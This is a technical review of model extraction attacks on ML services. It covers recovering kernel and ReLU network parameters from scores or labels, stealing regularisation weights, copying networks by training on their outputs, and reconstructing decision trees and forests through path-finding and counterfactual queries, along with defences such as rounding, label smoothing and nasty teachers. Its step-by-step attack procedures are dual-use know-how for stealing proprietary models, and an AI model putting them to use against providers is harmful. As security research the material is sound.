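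A service can also give unreliable answers on purpose. In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) analyse a server that picks labels at random in part of the input space, such as a band around the boundary. Under their assumptions, if this makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers wrong, an attacker who fits a model to the answers is not guaranteed a copy that disagrees with the target at a rate below $\varepsilon$. This result doesn't cover attackers who use other methods. If the band is equally wide on both sides of a linear boundary, an attacker could find the band's edges, where the answers stop being erratic, and place the boundary halfway between them.

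### Kernel models

A kernel SVM is linear in its transformed features, so the attack depends on how many of these there are. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 on two original features gives a score of the form

$$c_0+c_1x_1+c_2x_2+c_3x_1^2+c_4x_1x_2+c_5x_2^2.$$

An attacker who sees raw scores can recover the six coefficients with six suitable queries. For an attacker who sees only labels, Tramèr and colleagues propose running Lowd and Meek's search in the transformed space. But the attacker can't change $x_1^2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed, so it may be simpler to collect points on the boundary, where the score is zero, and solve the resulting equations. Five such points usually determine the curve. With 100 original features, however, there are 5,151 coefficients for degree 2 and 176,851 for degree 3.

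The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many transformed features, so this approach fails. But the score is still a finite sum over training examples,

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+b,$$

and an attacker can treat both the coefficients $\alpha_i$ and the examples $x_i$ as unknowns. The equations are no longer linear, and solving them reveals training data. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a kernel logistic regression whose score used 20 images of digits. They solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns, and the solution contained recognisable versions of the training images.

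With an L2 penalty, the size of each $\alpha_i$ at the minimum is proportional to the slope of the training loss on that example. Logistic loss therefore keeps every training example in the sum, while hinge loss drops those with score margins above 1 and keeps only the "support vectors". So an SVM may have fewer unknowns to recover, and it exposes only its support vectors. Developers can also shorten the logistic sum by choosing a subset of examples in advance, as in the experiment with 20 images.

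Tramèr and colleagues attacked Gaussian-kernel SVMs using only the labels they returned, so they had no scores to put into equations. Instead, they trained copies on the labels, and these agreed with the originals over 99 per cent of the time, using about 2,050 queries on average.

### Recovering the regularisation weight

An attacker who knows a model's parameters and its training data can sometimes work out part of the training objective. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, recover $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Their method relies on the gradient of a smooth objective being zero at its minimum, so the gradients of the loss and the weighted penalty must cancel there.

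For a linear model without a bias and with a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, the balance is

$$-\sum_i\phi'(z_i)\,y_i x_i=2\lambda w.$$

Substituting the slope of square loss gives the equation for ridge regression, and substituting the slope of logistic loss gives the one for logistic regression:

$$\sum_i(y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i=\lambda w,\qquad \sum_i\frac{y_i x_i}{1+e^{z_i}}=2\lambda w.$$

The attacker can calculate every term except $\lambda$. Each weight gives one equation in this single unknown, so Wang and Gong use least squares to find the value of $\lambda$ that best fits all the equations.

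Suppose a classifier with one feature is trained on a positive example at 2 and a negative example at −1, and its trained weight is 0.5. The score margins are then 1 and 0.5, and the right-hand side of the balance equation is $2\lambda\times0.5=\lambda$.

| Loss | Pull of the positive example | Pull of the negative example | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
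| Hinge | Between 0 and 2 | 1 | Between 1 and 3 |

The same weight fits all three losses, each with a different $\lambda$. An attacker therefore has to know the loss to recover $\lambda$, and Wang and Gong acknowledge that finding the loss and $\lambda$ together may be impossible.

The last row shows the difficulty with hinge loss. The positive example sits exactly at the kink, where the slope jumps from −1 to 0, and at the minimum it can exert any pull between those implied by the two slopes, so every $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 produces the same weight, 0.5. Wang and Gong use only examples with score margins below 1, which excludes the one at the kink and gives an estimate of 1 here even if the developer chose 3. An attacker could instead treat the pull of each example at the kink as another unknown. That works when the model has more weights than examples at the kink, but this model has one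 of each.

In practice, the relative error in $\lambda$ was below 0.0001 for the regression methods tested. Wang and Gong also report accurate estimates for logistic regression, SVMs and small neural networks, though these were less accurate than for ridge regression. An exact formula gives the ridge weights, but the other algorithms stop a short distance from the minimum, and the error in $\lambda$ grows roughly in proportion to that distance.

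A developer can deliberately move the weights away from the minimum by rounding them before release. The table shows how many times larger the error became when the developer rounded each weight to one decimal place.

| Model | Dataset | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (square loss, L2 penalty) | Diabetes | $10^{11}$ |
| Lasso (square loss, L1 penalty) | Diabetes | $10^{2}$ |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | Madelon | $10^{5}$ |
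| SVM with squared hinge loss, L2 penalty | Madelon | $10^{6}$ |
| SVM with ordinary hinge loss, L2 penalty | Madelon | $10^{2}$ |

Wang and Gong conclude that rounding protects cross-entropy and squared hinge loss better than ordinary hinge loss. This makes sense because an example's influence on the parameters under hinge loss depends only on which side of the kink it is on, and rounding moves few examples across it. But they compare how much the error grew rather than how large it became. A very accurate estimate can get much worse and still be good, so the growth figures alone don't show which loss leaves the attacker with the worst estimate. Lasso is a clearer case, since the attacker's error stayed below about 0.001 even after rounding. Rounding to one decimal changed the models' own accuracy or prediction error by less than 2 per cent.

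Few outsiders have a model's training data, but customers who upload their own data to a training service do. Wang and Gong tested this case on Amazon's service, where the search for a good $\lambda$ was the expensive step. They trained a logistic regression on 3 per cent of the data, recovered its weights with 200 queries and solved for $\lambda$. They then used that value to retrain on all the data. The resulting model cost \$0.16 instead of \$1.02, and its accuracy differed by 0.92 per cent from that of the more expensive model.

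### ReLU networks with visible scores

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,u)$, where $u$ is a linear function of the unit's inputs. The network's score is a linear function of its input as long as no unit switches on or off, so its slope changes only where some unit has $u=0$.

An attacker who sees raw scores can find where a ReLU unit switches on or off by moving the input along a straight line and watching for a sudden change in the scores' slope. Suppose a network with one hidden layer contains the term $3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2+0.5)$. When the input crosses the line where this unit switches on, the gradient changes by (6, −3). The attacker measures the gradient on both sides and subtracts to get the unit's weights up to an unknown factor. The position of the crossing then gives its bias.

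The sign of the factor is harder to find because

$$\max(0,u)=u+\max(0,-u).$$

A unit with the opposite sign produces the same bend, and the two differ only by a linear term that other parts of the network could supply. A layer of 64 units has about $2\times10^{19}$ possible combinations of signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes searching through these combinations as the main obstacle for a 2020 attack, until Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for recovering the signs in 2024. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the process on the second.

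None of these steps uses the training loss. The attack exploits the shape of the ReLU function, so it would also work on an untrained network with random weights. Even a perfect attack can't determine the scale of individual units, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function.

The objective can still have an indirect effect through the size of the scores. If a two-class service returns probabilities to five decimal places, it reports 1.00000 whenever the log-odds exceed about 12, and in that range the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the input. Cross-entropy training tends to produce large scores, while label smoothing limits their size. A network trained with label smoothing could therefore give useful replies over more of the input space.

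### ReLU networks with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels can't see the slope change, but can find the decision boundary, which is also made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a unit's switching surface. Carlini and colleagues showed that these bends are enough to recover a network in polynomial time. The attacker finds a boundary point between two inputs with different labels, then moves along the flat piece until it bends. Several bends caused by the same unit reveal its switching surface, which gives the unit's weights up to a factor. A separate step determines that factor's sign.

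*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described an earlier attack that needed exponential time to recover the signs. Its experiments used at most four hidden units, according to Carlini and colleagues, who reported recovering 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units. Their attack is less practical than this result suggests. Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that the sign-recovery experiments on trained networks read the boundary directions and unit states from inside the model. A later black-box demonstration used an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

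The method must also work out which bends belong to the same unit, and the reported experiments did not include the time this takes. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that the original procedure would need about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to sort 100,000 bends for the first layer of a network of that size. Their own procedure took 6.4 hours, but they still used access to the network's internals to find the bends.

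Chen and colleagues also attacked a smaller network trained on MNIST, with four hidden layers of 64 units, using only labels at every stage. They recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 units in the third, but not the signs. The second layer took about 1.8 billion queries, which would have cost roughly \$900,000 at Google's minimum price in 2016. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries.

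Ito and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The copies included every unit except those that never or almost never switched between active and inactive. Each copy gave the same label as its target on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but this doesn't show how often they agree on real images.

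Their main advance is finding the signs without further queries. The method compares a unit's weights with the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend, and relies on a statistical difference between the side where the unit is on and the side where it is off. With 50 bends per unit, it correctly found 506 of 510 signs in a larger trained network, whereas the earlier method used between 100 and 1,000 bends. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes another method based on boundary directions that also recovers all the signs in polynomial time.

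Training made the attack by Ito and colleagues harder in some respects. The weights of different units in trained networks tend to point in similar directions, which distorts the comparison, so they had to correct for this. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, that the service accepts any numbers as input, and that the network runs in high-precision arithmetic. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would limit inputs to 256 brightness levels per pixel, which is too coarse to locate a bend precisely.

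## Copying a model by training on its outputs

Recovering a network's parameters from its replies can take billions of queries. An attacker who only wants similar predictions can instead train a substitute model to imitate the target. They choose inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, save the target's replies $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and train the substitute $g$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(g(x_i),\,r_i\bigr),$$

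where $\ell$ measures how far the substitute's output is from the reply. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes extraction in this form, with labels, probabilities or scores as the replies. The attacker picks $\ell$, so the target's own training objective matters only through the replies.

### Which predictions a copy reproduces

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies attacks by whether the attacker has images like the target's training data, unrelated images or none at all. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber measured how much the images matter when the target returns only labels in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). The table gives the fidelity, in per cent, of ResNet-18 copies of a CIFAR-10 network that was 93.61 per cent accurate. The attacker had pretrained the copies on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

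| Query images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.50 | 91.01 | 93.40 |
| CINIC-10 (similar photographs) | 71.49 | 84.69 | 89.64 |
| Output of an image generator | 66.32 | 73.40 | 77.28 |

Copies reproduce a target's correct answers far better than its mistakes. A ResNet-34 copy of the same target, trained with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, matched it on 98.4 per cent of the test images that the target got right and 21.1 per cent of those it got wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies. Fidelity can slightly exceed accuracy, however, as one of their copies had a fidelity of 91.95 per cent to a target with an accuracy of 91.76 per cent. The choice of queries may also explain part of the pattern, because a network usually labels its own training images almost perfectly, so an attacker who queries those images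 sees few of its mistakes.

A loss that makes the target more accurate will probably also make copies agree with it more often, even if the loss does nothing else to help the attacker. This complicates any comparison of training objectives. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2019) argues that training on a target's outputs is a poor way to reach very high fidelity.

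### What probabilities add to labels

In Oliynyk and colleagues' review, every paper that compared training on the target's probabilities with training on its labels found that probabilities produced better copies. Probabilities also show which other classes the target treats as similar to the predicted class.

How much of this reaches the copy depends on the target's confidence. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from Hinton and colleagues of a network that, given a handwritten 2, assigns a probability of $10^{-6}$ to "3" and $10^{-9}$ to "7". The image evidently looks more like a 3 than a 7, but numbers this small barely affect the copy's loss. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities makes the difference visible. The table shows the effect, assuming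 these are the only three classes.

| $T$ | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.726 | 0.182 | 0.091 |

The attacker can do this without the provider's help, by dividing the logarithms of the returned probabilities by $T$ and normalising again. But if the service rounds to five decimal places, it returns 1, 0 and 0, and no temperature can recover the similarities. An attacker can therefore learn a good deal more than labels from an overconfident network trained with cross-entropy, unless the service rounds its replies.

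A provider can reduce overconfidence by raising the temperature after training or by using label smoothing during training. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared the two on a CIFAR-100 network. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.150 with neither method, 0.021 with temperature adjustment and 0.024 with label smoothing. Although the two methods reduce the gap by similar amounts, they leave an attacker with different information. Raising the temperature divides every score by the same number, which preserves the similarities between classes, whereas label smoothing changes the scores the network learns.

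### Teachers trained with label smoothing

Most of the evidence on smoothing comes from knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" network to match the probabilities that a "teacher" network outputs, often to get a smaller version of their own model. Extraction by imitation uses the same procedure, but in distillation the student normally learns from the teacher's own training images, and researchers report the student's accuracy rather than its fidelity.

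Label smoothing pushes the wrong classes towards equal scores. Müller and colleagues found that the features of each class then form a tight cluster, so all training images of dogs are about equally similar to cats. They also estimated how much the difference between two class scores reveals about which of 600 training images the network was given. Late in training, the estimate for the network trained with label smoothing was only slightly above the one bit needed to identify the class.

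Teachers trained with label smoothing produced worse students. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67 per cent, and its student had 0.74 per cent. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate of 0.59 per cent, but its student had 0.91 per cent. The first teacher also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the second did not, so smoothing wasn't the only difference. A better-controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than networks trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse, while students of teachers trained without it always did better.

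*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (Shen et al., 2021) reached the opposite conclusion, that smoothing does not harm students. Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the conflict to the temperature. They trained students only on the probabilities of teachers that had been trained with and without label smoothing of 0.1. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 students of ResNet-50 teachers on ImageNet and on a collection of bird photographs.

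| $T$ | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, smoothed | Birds, ordinary | Birds, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 73.6 | 67.2 |

Training the teacher with label smoothing hurts the student only at higher temperatures. Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute this to the student's features for one class drifting towards those of similar classes, such as from one breed of poodle towards another. The targets may also become too flat. With 1,000 classes and smoothing of 0.1, a perfectly fitted teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.90. At $T=2$ this falls to 0.09, and the other 0.91 is spread over the 999 wrong classes.

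Label smoothing offers little protection because the attacker chooses the temperature. In five teacher-student pairs for image classification, each using its best temperature, smoothing changed the student's accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.8 points. Smoothing may hide even less from an attacker who lacks the training images, because Müller and colleagues found that the tight clusters it produces spread out on images the network had not seen.

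### Copying adversarially trained networks

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested whether defending a network against adversarial examples makes it easier to copy. Their target networks classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers from street photographs (SVHN). They made the defended versions by generating adversarial examples from the training images, adding them to the training set and retraining. They used PGD to generate the examples for some versions and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, for others.

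The attacker queried the CIFAR-10 and SVHN targets with up to 50,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the digit classifier with pictures of clothes. The attacker then trained a copy of each target, with a different architecture from the target's, on the probabilities it returned. The table shows the copies' fidelity on SVHN for the ordinary target and four of the eight defended ones.

| Target | Target's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 | 50,000 |
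|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14 | 57.50 | 72.01 | 84.84 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 96.41 | 63.35 | 78.74 | 86.97 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | 96.37 | 61.85 | 76.03 | 84.62 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 96.40 | 63.37 | 75.59 | 87.37 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 96.47 | 65.83 | 76.76 | 86.28 |

With 15,000 queries, copies of all eight defended targets had higher fidelity than the copy of the ordinary target, by up to 8.3 points. With 50,000 queries, the largest gain was 2.5 points, and one defended target was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Khaled and colleagues report gains of up to 1.2 times across their experiments, with less than three quarters of the queries. Two other rows of their results, for FGSM and PGD at $\varepsilon=0.03$, have identical figures at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which looks like a transcription error.

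All nine SVHN targets were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Adversarial training may make the network less confident on unfamiliar images, which would make its probabilities more informative. If this is the reason, the advantage should disappear when the attack is repeated with labels alone. The larger training set could also explain the difference. A control network trained on the same number of extra images with random noise would show whether the adversarial examples matter.

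The result also may not extend to standard adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples throughout training and usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. But the defended targets here were slightly more accurate than the undefended one.

Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of defended targets resisted adversarial examples about as well as the targets did, and better than copies of ordinary targets. Both kinds of copy learned from the same images, which came from outside the targets' training data. Khaled and colleagues suggest that learning from such images helps copies generalise well, but this can't explain why copies of ordinary targets were less robust. According to the paper's discussion, the test examples were designed to fool the target rather than the copy, so the experiment measures resistance to transfer attacks. A white-box attack on each copy might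 remove much of the apparent robustness.

### Training a network to be a bad teacher

A developer can also make resistance to copying part of the training objective. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, first train an ordinary network and freeze it. They then train a second network with the same architecture, the "nasty teacher", to minimise

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{\tau}(x),\,q^{\tau}(x)\bigr).$$

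Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities from the nasty and ordinary networks, and the superscript means that both use temperature $\tau$. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses to measure the difference between probabilities. The first term keeps the nasty network's predictions correct, and the second pushes its probabilities for the other classes away from the ordinary network's. The nasty network therefore gives high scores to several unrelated classes, such as "dog" for a picture of a bird.

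On CIFAR-100, this lowered a ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy only from 77.44 to 77.42 per cent, but it made some students much less accurate. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found two ways around the defence. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Student | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high temperature | Nasty, averaged models |
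|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 58.38 | 62.35 | 58.62 | 61.21 | 61.31 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | 71.01 | 71.06 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | 74.04 | 75.23 |

The simpler attack raises the temperature to around 50 or more, which shrinks the false peaks, and then mixes the result with the correct label so that the right class stands out again. The other attack uses the defence's own training method. The attacker trains a new network to disagree with the nasty teacher, then another to disagree with that one, and averages their outputs. Each network has different false peaks, so averaging weakens them and leaves the class similarities that the networks share.

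The high-temperature attack also worked without the true labels, raising ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4 to 74.2 per cent. It recovered less without any images, raising the plain CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.4 to only 26.0 per cent.

A more basic limit of this kind of defence is that an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, since the nasty teacher's top prediction is as accurate as the ordinary network's. At best, the objective protects the model as well as returning only labels would, and the provider could do that instead. Jandial and colleagues propose a stronger version that cuts a ShuffleNetV2 student's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 79.7 to 73.2 per cent under ordinary distillation. It also lowers the teacher's accuracy by about two points, and an attacker can still train on the labels.

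Other defences add noise to the replies and leave training unchanged. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scales the variance of the noise by the square of the typical gap between the two highest scores. The target's training objective still matters, because a loss that produces larger gaps requires more noise for the same effect. Attackers can filter out some kinds of noise. *Neural Honeytrace* describes one attack that averages the replies to several altered versions of each input.

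### The copier's own loss

The attacker's choice of loss $\ell$ can matter as much as the target's training objective, and the two are easy to confuse because both may be cross-entropy. The choice of $\ell$ matters especially in data-free extraction, where the attacker has no suitable images and trains a generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. Training the generator requires information about how the disagreement changes with the input, which depends partly on the target's gradient. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) describes attacks that estimate this gradient from queries alone.

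Suppose a two-class target has score $f$ and probability $p$, and the copy has score $g$ and probability $q$. If the attacker measures disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence, its input gradient is

$$p(1-p)(f-g)\,\nabla_x f+(q-p)\,\nabla_x g.$$

For the L1 loss on the scores, $|f-g|$, the gradient is $\nabla_x f-\nabla_x g$ when $f$ is larger and $\nabla_x g-\nabla_x f$ when $g$ is larger. The table compares the weights on $\nabla_x f$ and $\nabla_x g$.

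| $f$ | $g$ | KL weight on $\nabla_x f$ | KL weight on $\nabla_x g$ | L1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 1, −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0066 | −0.011 | 1, −1 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.0007 | −0.0007 | 1, −1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.00005 | −0.00008 | 1, −1 |

The gradient of the Kullback-Leibler divergence shrinks as the copy improves and also when both models are confident. Cross-entropy tends to train the target to produce large scores, which slows down an attacker who uses this divergence. An L1 loss on the scores avoids both problems, but only if the attacker can recover the target's scores from unrounded probabilities. If the L1 loss is applied to the probabilities instead, its gradient also shrinks when the models are confident. When the loss is applied to the scores, its gradient stays just as large when they almost match, so the attacker has to reduce the step size for the copy to converge.

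An experimenter who trains copies with only one loss could wrongly conclude that a target model trained with cross-entropy resists extraction, when an attacker could copy it by using a different loss.

### Isolating the target's loss

Few studies seem to change only the target's loss and then measure fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues varied the target's architecture and pretraining, and *No Free Efficiency* (2026) measures the effect of efficient training methods, such as data selection, on model stealing. The distillation experiments isolate smoothing, but they measure the student's accuracy rather than its fidelity.

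A suitable experiment would train the same architecture on the same data with cross-entropy, label smoothing, square loss and a multi-class hinge loss, using several random seeds for each. These target models should have nearly equal accuracy, since accuracy affects fidelity. The attacker would send every target the same images from outside the training set and receive labels, rounded probabilities or full scores. The attacker would tune the copying loss and temperature separately for each target, using a validation set of its replies.

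The experimenter would then measure fidelity, or how often the copy agrees with the target, separately on images the target gets right, images it gets wrong and images near its decision boundary. They would also measure how often two targets trained separately with the same loss agree, because a copy that agrees with its target no more often than that has learned the task but little about the particular model. If fidelity differs between losses when the service returns scores but not when it returns only labels, the difference comes from the information in the scores. If the difference remains with labels alone, some losses have probably produced boundaries that are easier to learn.

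## Extracting decision trees and ensembles

An attacker can often copy a decision tree exactly, whereas a substitute trained on a neural network's outputs usually disagrees with it somewhere. Each leaf of the tree covers a box in the input space, and each side of the box is a threshold on one feature. The output jumps at the threshold, so the attacker can locate it by changing only that feature and using bisection (repeated halving). For a feature that runs from 0 to 100, 17 halvings locate the threshold to within 0.001. The same threshold applies along the whole side of the box because it doesn't depend on the other features. A neural network's boundary can bend, so finding a point on it locates the boundary only near that point.

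Bisection needs a visible jump, however. If two neighbouring leaves return the same reply, the attacker can't see the threshold between them.

### Path-finding

Tramèr and colleagues (2016) extracted logistic regressions and also described a path-finding attack on trees. The attack assumes that each reply identifies the leaf the input reached. In their example, a tree uses two features, colour and a size between 0 and 100. The attacker starts with a red input of size 50, which reaches leaf 2.

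1. Query sizes 0 and 100, keeping the colour red. The replies come from leaves 1 and 5, so there is at least one threshold in between.
2. Bisect. The thresholds turn out to be 40 and 60, so leaf 2 covers sizes above 40 and up to 60.
3. Try the other colours at size 50. They all lead to other leaves, so leaf 2 accepts only red.
4. Repeat from an input in each new leaf until no more appear.

Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so if both ends of a search return the same leaf, every point between them does too, and the attacker can stop that search. For a tree with $m$ leaves and $d$ numerical features of range $b$, the attack needs at most about $d\,m^2\log_2(b/\varepsilon)$ queries to find every threshold to a precision of $\varepsilon$. The bound is quadratic in $m$ because the attacker searches from every leaf, and each search can meet up to $m$ thresholds.

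Services don't normally reveal which leaf an input reaches, so Tramèr and colleagues used the prediction and its confidence together in place of a leaf identifier. They tested the attack on eight trees that users of BigML, an online machine learning service, had made public. The table shows six of them, with percentage fidelity first on test data and then on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space.

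| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct replies | Queries | Test fidelity | Uniform fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100 | 100 |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100 | 100 |
| Credit risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100 | 100 |
| Whether an email is important | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.13 | 99.90 |
| Whether an email is spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20 | 100.00 |
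| How a person likes their steak | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45 | 86.40 |

The attack copied a tree perfectly whenever each leaf returned a different response. It failed on the steak tree, whose 193 leaves shared 28 responses, and it used few queries there only because it reached just a fraction of the leaves.

BigML also accepted inputs with missing features, and stopped at the first node that tested a missing feature. An attacker could therefore work down from the root one split at a time. This reduced the number of queries needed to extract the tax tree to 29,609, which would cost between \$3 and \$148 at BigML's prices. Copying the steak tree perfectly took 4,013 queries.

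Withholding confidence values weakens this attack much more than it weakens attacks on linear models. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) reran path-finding on ten trees that returned only their predictions. The attack perfectly copied one of them, a regression tree whose leaves each predict a different number. On a two-class diabetes tree with 126 leaves, it ended after 193 queries with a fidelity of 54 per cent, little better than guessing. Even with distinct predictions, the attack on another regression tree, which had 144 features, exceeded the experiment's one-hour limit.

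Different leaves of a two-class tree can return the same label, which can hide the tree's structure from an attacker. Suppose a tree predicts "no" for sizes up to 40, "yes" from 40 to 60 and "no" above 60. Queries at 0 and 100 both return "no", so an attacker who assumes they reached the same leaf will miss the "yes" region between them.

Rounding has a similar effect, because it makes more leaves return the same response. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidences to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, although it still recovered the structure of two trees until the service rounded to two places. Rounding to four places did not affect their attacks on logistic models. Rounding a regression tree's confidences does not help the provider, because the predictions already identify the leaves.

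Attackers with access to the hardware, which ordinary customers of an online service lack, can do better. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) induced faults in the device and, in an idealised experiment, recovered a tree with 158 leaves in 5,355 queries, compared with 10,342 for path-finding. Sander and colleagues used side-channel information from the processor to copy all ten of their trees perfectly from plain predictions.

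### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

Some services explain a decision by returning a counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different prediction. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved a smaller loan. The nearest counterfactual to a correctly classified input is also the closest adversarial example to it. A service that returns nearest counterfactuals therefore shows the customer how far each input is from the decision boundary.

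Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use these replies to copy trees and forests exactly. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack keeps a list of unexplored regions, which starts with the whole input space. The attacker takes a region from the list, queries its centre and asks for the nearest input in the region with a different prediction. If there is one, the attacker splits the region at the value that changed and adds the parts to the list. If there isn't, the whole region has the same label and the attacker doesn't need to search it further.

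In their example, inputs have two features, both between 0 and 1. The attacker first queries (0.5, 0.5), and the reply gives (0.5, 0.4) as the nearest input with a different prediction. Only the second feature has changed, so the attacker splits the square at 0.4 on that feature. The attacker then queries the centre of the upper part, (0.5, 0.7), and finds the next threshold at 0.7 on the first feature. Each reply gives both the feature and the exact threshold. Without these replies, the attacker would need a separate bisection for every feature they tried.

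The attack recovers the function rather than the original tree, so it doesn't need to tell leaves apart and can ignore a threshold that separates two leaves with the same label. It also works on forests for this reason, because a forest's predictions are constant within boxes and a single, possibly much larger, tree can always reproduce them. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that ensembles would be harder to extract but had not tested any.

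The attack requires the service to return the nearest counterfactual, because any other could overshoot the threshold. It also requires the service to search within a region the attacker chooses. Real services may not do either of these things.

### Worst-case cost and measured cost

If feature $j$ has $s_j$ different thresholds, Khouna and colleagues' formula for the worst case simplifies to

$$2\prod_j (s_j+1)-1$$

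queries. The thresholds divide the input space into $\prod_j(s_j+1)$ cells. In the worst case, the attacker needs one query to finish each cell and one for each split that separates them. With $n$ thresholds spread evenly over $p$ features, the formula becomes $2(1+n/p)^p-1$, so the cost depends heavily on how many features the tree uses. The table shows this for 12 thresholds.

| Features used | Thresholds on each | Worst-case queries |
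|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 97 |
| 3 | 4 | 249 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,457 |
| 12 | 1 | 8,191 |

Even someone who already knew the tree would need at least 25 queries to confirm it, one for each of its 12 thresholds and 13 leaves. The attack can need far more because it splits a whole region at a threshold, even if the tree tests that threshold in only one corner of the region. This can divide a single leaf into hundreds of pieces, each needing its own query. Khouna and colleagues prove that no divide-and-conquer attack of this type can guarantee a better ratio of queries used to the minimum needed, wherever in the region it places its queries.

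Extraction took much less effort in their experiments. They trained random forests on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and copied each one with perfect fidelity. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so a forest with ten times as many nodes needed only about 2.4 times as many queries. Large forests contain a lot of redundancy, and a much smaller tree can often make the same predictions. But COMPAS is an easy case because it has only five features, three of which are binary and can have only one threshold each. The results don't show how well the attack would work on a forest that uses 50 features.

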